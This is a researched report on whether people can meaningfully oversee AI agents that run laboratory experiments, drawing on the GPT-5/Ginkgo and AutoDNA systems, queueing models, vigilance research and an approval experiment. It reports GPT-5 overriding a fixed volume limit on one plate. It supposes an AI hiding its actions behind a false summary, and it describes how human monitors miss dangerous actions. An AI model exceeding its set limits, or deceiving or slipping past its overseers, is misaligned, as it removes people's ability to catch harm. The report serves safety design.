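# Human oversight of AI systems that handle hazardous materials

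## Laboratories run by AI, and the people who oversee them

In an autonomous laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. In the newest of them, the software is an AI agent, an AI model that acts over many steps using tools such as instrument commands. A run can last for days while the staff do little except refill supplies. If an AI system runs the experiments, what can the person in charge still do?

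Human oversight means that people check an AI system's plans, actions and results, and can change or stop them. Some people doubt that this checking can be meaningful in a laboratory that works faster than its staff can think and draws on more fields than any one of them has studied. Others think people can stay in control if they approve the work in stages, monitor it, and rely on automatic limits for whatever happens too fast for them. Which view is right matters most where the materials could hurt someone. To judge between them, it helps to know which tasks machines do in existing laboratories and which the staff still do.

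### The laboratory cycle

Chemists and biologists commonly describe experimental work as a cycle with four stages: design, make, test and analyse. In an autonomous laboratory, an AI model takes a goal, such as a cheaper way to make a protein, and designs a batch of experiments. Software turns the design into instructions for each instrument, and robots make the samples by measuring out liquids, mixing them and holding them at the right temperature. Instruments test the samples, for example by measuring how brightly they glow. The readings go back to the AI model, which analyses them and designs the next batch. The staff set the goal, decide which materials the robots can reach, load and unload the machines, and repair what breaks.

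A laboratory is autonomous when its analysis of results feeds back into the design of its experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) counts a laboratory as self-driving only when the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results form a closed loop, so a robot that repeats one fixed protocol does not qualify.

AI-run laboratories predate today's chatbots. King and his collaborators built Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s, and then Eve, which searched for drug candidates. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, later allowed people to instruct a laboratory in ordinary language and have the AI write software and plan long sequences of work. They also expanded what researchers hoped to automate. *AutoLabs*, a paper on AI agents for chemistry, lists real-time monitoring among the jobs that a fully autonomous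 laboratory would take over, along with literature search, design and robotic work. Monitoring is one of the main ways people oversee experiments, so this plan would also move some of the checking to the machine.

### GPT-5 and the Ginkgo laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, have published one of the more detailed accounts of this cycle at work. They connected GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that scientists run remotely through software. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. It uses the protein-making machinery from broken-up bacteria, mixed with DNA, salts, energy sources and other ingredients. Small changes to the recipe can matter a great deal, and it is hard to predict which ones will help, so the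 problem suits a laboratory that can try thousands of recipes.

Smith, Wong and colleagues report in the companies' own paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, that the system tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates (trays with 384 small wells each) in six months. The cost of the test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the best earlier result of $698. The six rounds of optimization account for 480 of the plates and 29,527 of the mixtures. The last three rounds took two months, which may explain why Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives two months for all 36,000 tests.

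The result warrants some caution because every author works or used to work for one of the two companies that paid for the study. WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) noted in June that the paper had not been peer reviewed. The 40% figure comes from reactions that staff tested by hand in small tubes, which generally yield more protein than the robots' plates. When the team tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, only six were produced in large enough amounts to show up on a standard gel.

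For the question of oversight, the more useful part of the paper is its record of who did what. People changed something in most of the rounds:

| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Reformulated several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately |
| 2 | 32 | Asked GPT-5 to rank the new reagents it had suggested, then bought those on sale |
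| 3 | 64 | Began adding the new reagents to the list; after the round, changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract |
| 4 | 48 | Gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, the paper with the earlier record, and fuller data |
| 5 | 62 | Kept broadly the same approach |
| 6 | 128 | Graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that human experts had written |

Performance improved most in the fourth round, after people had improved the DNA template and the cell extract and given the model new tools and reading material. The paper does not separate these effects, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-5. OpenAI seems to accept that the work still depends on people. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the company's announcement of the work, lists the need for human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling among the limitations.

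Software checked each design against a template before the plate ran. The template fixed the plate's layout, the controls, the number of repeats, and the reagents and volumes that GPT-5 could use. Some designs failed, so the team had the model produce twice as many as the team needed. In some rounds, the team used a second language model, playing a senior scientist, to choose among the designs that passed. In others, it used random selection or the rubric. Smith and colleagues do not describe any step in which a person approved each plate.

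People still had two important jobs. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that tell the robots how to move and dispense, and deliberately kept GPT-5 out of that work. They also controlled which materials the robots had. GPT-5 could request new enzymes, but it could use one only if somebody bought it and loaded it into the machine, and no supplier sold most of the enzymes it requested. That limit was commercial, but the same control over materials could be used for safety. Eight employees prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, and six monitored remotely. Ginkgo's founders told WKNO that people are still needed to supply the right questions and constraints.

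Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design faults, and the team found both only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a base ingredient to make room for others, so the reactions were larger than the specification allowed. In the other, GPT-5 made a unit-conversion error in its code, so every well received two sugars and none of the other ingredients the model was supposed to choose. The engineers then added a template rule that blocks the overfilling error.

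Two faults in 480 is a low rate, and here each one wasted only a plate. Still, both designs had passed the automatic check. Such a check stops the mistakes its developers anticipated, and the team learned about the others from the results, which is acceptable when working with a glowing protein.

### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives more of the work to AI. It runs experiments on DNA and RNA, such as building, copying and sequencing strands. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, a 2025 preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues, had already described the design.

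The system divides the job among six AI agents. A planner writes the experimental procedure, with help from an agent that searches the literature and another that tracks which reagents are in stock. A programming agent turns the procedure into code for the instruments. To do this, it first reads each instrument's technical documents and reduces the instrument's operation to a few simple commands. A machine that heats and cools samples, for instance, has one command to set the temperature and one to start. An execution agent schedules the code, runs it and reports the results. If the results fall short of the goal, the sixth agent suggests why, and the planner revises the procedure.

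This goes well beyond the Ginkgo arrangement, in which GPT-5 filled in recipes on a form and people wrote the robots' instructions. In AutoDNA, the agents write those instructions too.

For their longest demonstration, Wu and colleagues had AutoDNA store a short quotation from Stephen Hawking in 78 strands of DNA and then read it back. In the preprint, the full cycle took 9,365 steps on 25 instruments over 162.9 hours, or about one step a minute for nearly a week, and the text came back intact. People intervened only to replenish reagents. The count is higher in the *Nature* version, which had 11,382 instrument operations on more than 20 kinds of equipment, according to *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese news article about the paper. 中村 adds that people still restock the supplies and maintain the machines.

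Two features of AutoDNA affect oversight. First, its designers intend it for non-specialists who type what they need in ordinary language, so the person who places an order may be unable to judge the resulting procedure. Second, its agents can change a procedure after it has started. In one test, three users' experiments competed for equipment, and one needed a heater that was already in use. The agents rewrote that experiment's program for a different instrument that could do the same job, which saved nearly three hours. This was sensible scheduling, but it means the machines can carry out a different procedure from the one a person read beforehand. With dangerous materials, somebody would have to decide in advance which substitutions the system may make.

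### Hazardous materials and how they come to cause harm

Both projects used small volumes of ordinary molecular-biology materials. In the Ginkgo project, staff grew a standard laboratory strain of bacteria and broke the cells open themselves, and an outside company produced most of the DNA, so the AI did not direct any work with living bacteria. The two demonstrations are good evidence that an AI system can direct a long series of real laboratory operations, but not that AI systems are handling dangerous materials without supervision.

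Neither team reports that happening, and there appears to be no well-documented public case anywhere. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a company with trade secrets or a government laboratory with classified work might choose not to publish a case. Some publicly reported capabilities could carry over. WKNO describes robots at Ginkgo passing a dish of live cells from one to another, in a laboratory that also engineers microbes for fertilizer. OpenAI wrote that the protein results "may have implications for biosecurity", which it says it assesses under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for severe risks.

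A hazardous material is one that can injure people or damage their surroundings if it escapes or if someone handles it wrongly. Four kinds matter most in a laboratory:

- Toxic materials poison people who breathe them in, swallow them or get them on their skin.
- Reactive materials can burn, explode or give off heat and gas, sometimes on contact with nothing more than air or water.
- Radioactive materials emit radiation that damages living tissue, and people cannot see or smell it.
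- Infectious materials contain organisms, such as bacteria or viruses, that cause disease. Even a small escape can grow, because the organisms multiply and can pass from one person to another.

Hazard depends on the circumstances as well as the substance. Two solutions that are safe on the shelf may react violently in the same flask. This is a particular concern when software chooses the mixtures, because even if each ingredient on a list is acceptable, some combinations may not be.

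Harm can come about in different ways, which call for different kinds of oversight. In an accident, such as when a valve sticks or a unit conversion goes wrong as it did on the Ginkgo plate, nobody wants the harm, and the people involved will usually welcome anything that catches the error.

Misuse is different because a person intends the harm and uses the laboratory to cause it. If that person is in charge, as may be the case, asking them to approve the plan achieves nothing. Someone else has to check it, such as the company that operates the laboratory or the one that supplies the materials.

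An AI system may also take a harmful action that no person asked for. King warns that AI scientists could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions". The system might pursue its goal in a way its users would have refused or, in the worst case, work against them and give a false account of what it is doing. The overfilled plate resembles the first case in a very mild form, since GPT-5 broke a fixed limit to fit in more ingredients. Nothing suggests that it hid anything. If a system did hide its actions, a reviewer who relied on its summary of the plan could miss them, so the reviewer would need measurements that the system could not alter.

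### Before, during and after an action

A person can check an action before it happens, while it is happening, or afterwards. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) adopts this division from earlier work on autonomous weapons and uses the terms ex-ante, in-flight and ex-post. In a laboratory, checking beforehand means reading the plan, setting limits and deciding which materials to stock. During the run, people watch the instruments and stop them if something looks wrong. Afterwards, they examine the results and records and correct what they can.

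The Ginkgo project had human oversight at all three stages: the template and the loading of reagents before each run, remote monitoring during it, and the discovery of the faulty plates afterwards. Outside researchers can also check results afterwards. In 2023, a paper from the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, outside researchers questioned the claims and the paper later needed a correction.

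Manheim and Homewood use the three moments to distinguish control from oversight, which laws and company policies often treat as the same. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during an action to prevent failure. Oversight either looks back at what has already happened or works at the level of management and policy, to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid them in future. They call the two together supervision. Their "oversight" is narrower than the everyday term, which covers any checking by people who have the power to step in. An interlock, a device that automatically blocks or stops an operation when a set condition is met, counts as control for them even though no person takes part at the time.

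The distinction between oversight and control is useful because detecting a problem and preventing it are separate abilities. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight can prevent harm only if some form of control backs it up. Ginkgo's staff exercised oversight when they noticed the overfilled plate, but this protected later plates only because they then used their control over the template to add a new rule. An employee who watches a dangerous reaction on a screen but cannot stop it can do little more than report the accident.

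Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot what to allow. Manheim and Homewood argue that it is impossible to design controls that limit failures if the setting changes or if nothing bounds what the system may do. By this reasoning, the Ginkgo system should be much easier to control than AutoDNA, because GPT-5 could vary only the recipe, while AutoDNA's agents write and rewrite the procedure. Oversight requires people who understand the system well enough to recognize a failure. During a run, they also need enough time to notice the problem and act before the damage occurs. Manheim and Homewood give a car's fuel injection as an example of a process that is too fast for this.

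Checking the AI's work afterwards avoids the time pressure, but it is a remedy only where people can undo or limit the damage. A journal can correct a paper, and a laboratory can throw away a plate. Once a toxic gas has reached the corridor, a review can only help prevent the next release. The more dangerous the material, the more depends on what people do before and during the run, when their knowledge and speed matter most.

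Manheim and Homewood accept that in some settings no available form of supervision will be enough, so they place the burden of proof on whoever builds or operates the system. The operator has to name the risk that a human supervisor is there to catch and explain how that person would recognize it in time to act. Saying that there is a human in the loop is not enough, because some organizations add one only as a formality.

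## The argument that people are too slow and know too few fields

An operator may face the objection that no one could explain how a supervisor would catch a failure in time, because computers are too fast for people and AI systems draw on more fields than any person can learn. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how AI agents fail, says that human supervision "does not scale easily" once an agent works faster than its reviewer or moves into a field the reviewer doesn't know.

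The best-known statements of the premises come from two organizations that study advanced AI in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction unless governments step in, and speed is one part of the case in MIRI's *The Problem*. Forethought, a research organization, argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Neither essay is about oversight in laboratories. Applied to a laboratory that handles hazardous materials, the argument has six premises:

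1. AI systems work much faster than people, and the gap will remain as they improve.
2. Companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, so the work grows faster than the number of people who could check it.
3. One AI system can be expert in many fields, while a person is expert in one or two.
4. To oversee an action, a person has to look at it, understand it, and be able to stop it before it does harm.
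5. Testing the system beforehand or reviewing its results afterwards cannot replace this.
6. Other AI systems cannot take over the checking, because they can fail in the same ways.

If all six are true, people cannot meaningfully oversee the laboratory.

MIRI supports the first premise by pointing out that transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip, can change state at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. It also observes that current AI systems write text and code orders of magnitude faster than people do, and it sees no reason for this advantage to disappear once AI can do everything else that people can.

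The next two premises are Forethought's. In March 2025 it estimated that the number of copies of an AI system that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because the systems were becoming ten times more efficient to run and the hardware was growing 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Forethought also expects AI researchers to be expert in many sciences at once and to carry ideas between them. To show how this could affect human decisions, it imagines a history in which the past century's technology arrived when it did, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

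The fourth premise is close to the standard in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which holds that oversight is meaningful only if people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. The fifth rules out two alternatives to that standard, testing agents beforehand and reviewing only their outputs. Developers build agents to cope with situations that nobody has listed, so no set of tests can cover everything an agent might do, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who review only the outputs miss errors. That paper concludes that people must supervise the system while it runs, which is when their slowness matters most. The last premise comes from *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents by law. The proposal warns that AI monitors run the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring can identify a problem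 without preventing it.

The argument would apply even to an AI system that was not superintelligent and had only the skills of several good technicians, if it worked fast and in many places at once.

### Three ways to fall behind

A supervisor can fail to keep up with a machine because of volume, reaction time or understanding. There may be too much work to review. The supervisor may see a fault but have too little time to step in before it causes harm. Or the supervisor may have plenty of time to read a plan but still be unable to judge whether it is dangerous.

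These problems can occur separately. A chemist who watches a single flask all day has no trouble with volume, but will react too late if the flask overheats in seconds. The problems also need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers helps with volume, but it doesn't help when a valve must close within a second, and it helps little when none of the reviewers understands the plan.

### How much there is to check

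Volume is the easiest of the three to calculate. In the protein project that OpenAI ran with Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 tested about 36,000 recipes in six months. At two minutes per recipe, reviewing them all would have taken a person 1,200 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week works about 1,040 hours in six months, so the project would have needed slightly more than one full-time reviewer. That is affordable for a project that already needed staff to prepare and load the materials.

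The answer depends heavily on what the reviewer checks. Smith and colleagues report that each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each, and that the project produced almost 150,000 data points. The review times in this table are assumptions:

| What the reviewer checks | Number in six months | Time for each | Total | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plate | 580 | 30 minutes | 290 hours | 0.3 |
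| Each recipe | 36,000 | 2 minutes | 1,200 hours | 1.2 |
| Each data point | 150,000 | 2 minutes | 5,000 hours | 4.8 |

Two minutes is also a short time to judge a recipe with about twenty ingredients. If each recipe had taken ten minutes to review, the project would have needed nearly six reviewers.

An average over six months hides the busy periods. The last three rounds covered about 15,000 recipes in two months. At two minutes each, a reviewer would have needed some 510 hours to check them, but two months contain only about 350 working hours. A reviewer who could almost keep up over the whole project would therefore have fallen well behind toward the end.

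AutoDNA, the system in Shanghai that writes its own instrument programs, is harder to follow step by step. Its longest run took 9,365 steps in just under a week. Reviewing each step for two minutes would take 312 hours, or a week's work for about eight people. Many of those steps, such as moving a plate from one machine to the next, presumably needed no human judgment, so it would not be sensible to review every step this way.

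Reviewing whole plates or plans takes far less work than reviewing each action, and it may catch the larger mistakes. One of GPT-5's two faulty plates had nothing but two sugars in every well, which a person would probably have noticed by glancing at the plate's list of ingredients. A mistake in a single well is easier to miss this way, and with hazardous materials one well may be enough to cause harm.

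### Why a queue fails before it is full

The review load is the share of reviewers' working time that incoming requests take up. Even when the load is below 100%, requests can wait a long time because they arrive at uneven intervals. Several may arrive together while the reviewer is busy, and the reviewer can't use an idle half hour in the morning to handle requests that arrive in the afternoon.

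Operations researchers have a standard model for this, the single-server queue. Suppose that one person reviews requests in the order they arrive. A review takes ten minutes on average, though some are longer and some shorter, so the person can handle six an hour. Requests arrive at random. In the long run, a new request finds this many others ahead of it:

load ÷ (1 − load)

At five requests an hour, the load is five sixths, and a new request has an average of five ahead of it. Each takes ten minutes, so the average wait is 50 minutes. At 5.7 requests an hour, the load is 95%, the average number ahead is 19, and the average wait is more than three hours.

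| Requests per hour | Review load | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4.5 | 75% | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 6 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing |

If requests rise by 14%, from five to 5.7 an hour, the wait nearly quadruples. A manager who saw the reviewer coping well at five an hour would have little warning of the longer wait.

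The model makes the problem look somewhat worse than it would be in practice. The waits are long-run averages, and a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would see shorter ones at first. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the waits would be half as long. With two reviewers sharing the 5.7 requests an hour, the average wait falls to about three minutes. Organizations should therefore keep reviewers well below full load, even though this means paying people who are sometimes idle.

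A long queue is not dangerous in itself if the laboratory waits for answers, because idle robots send no new requests and the queue stops growing. But some processes cannot safely wait, such as a half-finished reaction that still gives off heat. Idle robots are also expensive, so managers may press reviewers to hurry or let routine requests through unread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can review. People's scrutiny then weakens, and the change may go unnoticed for a long time because nothing has gone wrong yet.

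### Switching speed and thinking speed

The premise about speed is weaker than MIRI's figure suggests. It takes a great many transistor switches or neuron firings to produce a thought. A language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for each word it writes, and each operation involves many transistors, while a brain has billions of neurons working simultaneously. If the ten-million ratio between transistor and neuron speeds carried over to thinking, an AI system would do ten minutes of human thinking in 60 millionths of a second.

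The gap in speed is far smaller in laboratories. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) timed an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as it chose which chemical samples to measure. The team had already measured a plate of 28 samples and stored the results. The agent picked a sample, received the stored reading, interpreted it and picked the next. For each series of 8 to 24 measurements toward one goal, its reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes in all, or roughly a minute per measurement. A chemist would probably take longer, but nowhere near ten million times longer.

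The instrument was much slower than the agent. Liu and colleagues assumed 15 minutes for each measurement, so the same campaigns would have occupied a real instrument for 2 to 6 hours. The chemistry took even longer, with reactions running for 16 hours before anyone measured them. Plates in the Ginkgo laboratory usually incubated for 20 hours, and sometimes for up to 30 when the machines were busy. An AI model that reasoned instantly would have shortened the longest Toronto campaign from just over six hours to six.

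While the instrument spends 15 minutes on one sample, a reviewer can read why the agent chose it and object to the next choice. However, the replays cover only one plate and one AI model, and Liu and colleagues point out that reasoning would take a larger share of the time on a faster instrument.

MIRI's second observation, about how fast AI systems write, holds up better. An agent can take a few minutes to write a plan that a specialist needs an afternoon to check. The difference in speed therefore matters most in paperwork and much less at the bench.

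### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case for human control. They think the outside world limits how fast AI can develop and spread, especially where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because developers could safely expand testing only a little at a time. Experiments with hazardous materials are more like driving than chess, because a failure may injure someone.

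Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow but believe this doesn't matter for most tasks, which don't require fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. For the few that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast parts, and people keep overall control.

They would also reject the fourth premise, at least if it means that a person must approve every action. They regard this as an extreme form of oversight that rarely lasts, because either the reviewer starts approving actions without properly checking them or the company loses business to a competitor with a less safe method. Between full approval and no oversight, they list audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something unusual happens, and circuit breakers, which automatically stop an operation when it crosses a safety threshold.

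This is a good answer to the claim that slow people cannot control fast machines, since they already do so in power stations. But engineers designed a reactor to do one thing, so they know which conditions it should stay within. Researchers build an autonomous laboratory to try things nobody has tried, so they may not know in advance which temperature or mixture is unsafe. The narrow tools work best where the chemistry is familiar.

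Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that in chess, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, though they expect few real-world tasks to turn out like this. If designing experiments became one of them, a reviewer could still refuse a plan, but would not understand it well enough to judge whether the refusal made anything safer.

### Parallel laboratories and pre-written scripts

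Physical experiments slow down an AI system only if it must wait for them one at a time. Forethought accepts that some research, such as drug trials in people, cannot go faster. It expects laboratories to make up for this by running more experiments in parallel, at first with human workers and later with robots, and by replacing some experiments with simulations.

Automated laboratories already run experiments in parallel. OpenAI says an autonomous laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, and Ginkgo's software runs many procedures at once on the same set of machines. Each reaction still takes as long as before, but more results and requests reach people each day.

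The queue model shows how slow experiments can overload a reviewer. Suppose a laboratory incubates 100 plates for 20 hours each and replaces each one as it finishes. On average, five plates finish every hour. If a person has to spend ten minutes on each before its next step, the average wait is 50 minutes, a small delay after a 20-hour incubation. With 114 plates, the average wait is more than three hours. Each experiment is as slow as before, but the reviewer now needs the time it leaves for study to check other plates.

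Scripts remove a different delay. An agent that decides each step as it goes pauses to reason between steps, and a person could use these pauses to check what it is doing. But an agent can also write a program in advance and leave it running. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched for promising molecules by computer simulation alone. A script evaluated the molecules two at a time, for a total of about six and a quarter hours. It attempted 44 evaluations and completed 39, with a median time of six and a half minutes per molecule. During the session, the operator sent 24 messages, and the agent responded on its own to 89 events reported by its monitoring software.

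If a script like this controlled laboratory instruments instead of simulations, it could issue each command as soon as the previous one finished, without waiting for the agent to reason. But scripts also help oversight, because a person can read one before it runs, and one careful reading of a fixed script may cover thousands of actions. This works only if the agent cannot edit the script after the person has read it, and AutoDNA's agents can edit their procedures.

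Simulations have a mixed effect too. They involve no hazardous material, so moving experiments onto a computer makes that part of the research safer. Forethought suggests that when physical experiments are scarce, it would be worth doing the equivalent of millions of years of human research to design the most useful ones. Each laboratory experiment would then rest on far more reasoning than any person could read. Because laboratory work is slow, a reviewer would have time to look at the plan, but would find it harder to see why it was designed that way.

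### Which premises survive

On volume, the second premise is right that AI systems can produce more work than people can check, but the operator can choose whether they do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) distinguishes institutions that control their caseload from those that don't. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals accept submissions from anyone, so AI-written submissions can grow faster than the staff who review them. A hospital that uses AI in diagnosis controls its caseload, so supervision there may keep pace. A laboratory is more like the hospital, because its managers decide how many robots to buy and can make them wait. A cloud laboratory with many outside customers has less control over what arrives, though it can still limit what it accepts. Volume is a real obstacle to checking each action, but if people check plans instead, the problem is having enough staff.

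The time a supervisor has to react depends on the material and the equipment, and has little to do with the AI's speed. Engineers call it the process safety time, the time from a fault to the harm if nobody intervenes. If a mixture overheats, it does so at the same rate whether a person or an AI system prepared it, and chemists faced reactions too fast for them long before AI. However, an AI system may continue before anyone notices a mistake. At AutoDNA's pace of about one step a minute, the system would take about five more steps if a supervisor needed five minutes to spot a fault and stop the run.

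The fourth premise therefore holds where harm follows a fault within seconds, because a person cannot be the main safeguard in those cases. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that emergency stops may not work on AI agents, and that the consequences of some actions may be impossible to reverse. But the sixth premise doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns AI systems that check other AI systems. A switch that cuts the heating at a set temperature contains no language model, so it will not share a language model's mistakes.

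The fifth premise is convincing for agents that write their own procedures, like AutoDNA's. It is much less convincing for a system confined to recipes, as GPT-5 was, because people can test the limits beforehand without predicting every recipe.

The third premise, about breadth, holds up best because it concerns understanding. Neither slower instruments nor a shorter queue would give a biologist the knowledge to judge an unfamiliar chemical reaction. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who find that overseeing AI at scale is hardest where a task is easy to perform and hard to verify. In a small example from the Toronto work, the agent identified the product of the reaction from its readings. To confirm this, three organic chemists reviewed the evidence, and the team then made a pure sample of the product for comparison.

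Researchers are trying to make such checking easier. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes two methods. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. Process reward models grade each step of reasoning. The evidence for debate is mostly theoretical. Grading by steps has worked mainly in mathematics and programming, where a step often has an answer that someone can verify. Open-ended work often lacks such answers.

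Laboratory reviewers only have to decide whether an experiment could hurt somebody, not whether it is the best one. For many materials, a competent safety officer can do this without following the rest of the science. It is harder when the danger comes from a combination of fields. A toxicologist may see nothing wrong with the ingredients, and an engineer may see nothing wrong with the heating program, even though heating those particular ingredients is dangerous.

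## How well people check what an AI asks them to approve

A reviewer with enough time and the right training can still approve something dangerous, because attention tends to fail when danger is rare. Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, mostly in people who watch displays or work alongside automatic equipment. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a test of how often people stop a dangerous action when an AI agent asks them to approve it, and found that about six in seven approved it.

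### Watching for something that rarely happens

Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research. The operators had extensive training and every reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch.

Mackworth recreated the task in a laboratory with a display like a clock face. The pointer moved in regular steps, and people had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter. Many later experiments found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

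People do worse when the events they are looking for are rare and when harmless events arrive quickly. An AI agent that sends a steady stream of routine requests would create both conditions. If one request in a thousand were dangerous and a reviewer handled 25 a day, the reviewer would see a dangerous request about once every eight working weeks.

Psychologists still argue about why people miss more signals as time goes on. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such tasks, separates two possible causes. Observers may become less sensitive, finding it harder to tell a signal from a harmless event, or they may become more reluctant to report anything and wait for stronger evidence. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review about 75 years of experiments and describe a long dispute over whether sensitivity falls. They also raise the simpler possibility that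 the observer has stopped looking.

These causes call for different remedies. A clearer warning may help a reviewer who can't tell a dangerous request from a safe one, but it won't help one who has stopped reading. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In other experiments, people who had practised with frequent signals later did better even when signals became rare. A laboratory could provide both feedback and practice by mixing fake dangerous requests into the queue and telling reviewers whether they caught them.

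Approving requests differs somewhat from watching a radar screen. A written request stays on the screen until somebody answers it, while a blip soon disappears. In some complex monitoring tasks, people's performance also declines little or not at all over time, although they still miss signals throughout. But reviewers face a different problem, because the proposals they receive come from a system that has usually been right, whereas a radar operator had to decide alone whether a blip was a submarine.

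### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice even when it is wrong. Complacency is failing to look for problems that the system hasn't pointed out. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied how people respond to each kind of error when it is the first after a run of correct advice. In a laboratory, a reviewer who believed an agent's false claim that a mixture was stable would be showing automation bias, while one who didn't think to ask about stability when the agent hadn't mentioned it would be showing complacency.

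*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Laboratory staff often work this way. A technician who answers an agent's requests while loading plates would be at risk of complacency. Giving the requests to someone with no other work would remove this competition, but that person might spend hours waiting for a request.

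People are less likely to question an automatic system once it seems to be right at least 70% of the time, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article about health care. AI agents can be right far more often than that. In the Ginkgo project, only two of 480 plates had faulty designs, so a reviewer who approved every plate without reading the design would have been right more than 99% of the time and would have had little reason to start reading.

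### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Automation can also leave people less able to step in when it fails, as *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued about industrial plants. Operators of an automated plant still have to watch for abnormal conditions and take over if one occurs, but they get less practice at running the plant and no longer have a detailed picture of what it is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its condition. An operator who has to take over immediately from an automatic system doesn't have that time, so they must act on very little information.

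She also drew on Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens (passage reproduced in the blog post *Ironies of automation*, 2020). Her claim goes further than Mackworth's results, since a 10% fall in accuracy is far from total failure, but it is still a good reason not to make a person the only protection against a rare fault.

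da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, apply Bainbridge's argument to autonomous laboratories. They worry that young scientists who train in such laboratories may never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong, or when to distrust an automated result. Theirs is an opinion article, and they don't measure any loss of skill. If they are right, though, the supply of people who can judge an agent's proposals will shrink as laboratories come to depend on agents.

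### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran commands (per-action approval). Users approved 97% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans to "auto mode", in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, instead checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

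Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

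The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

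People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

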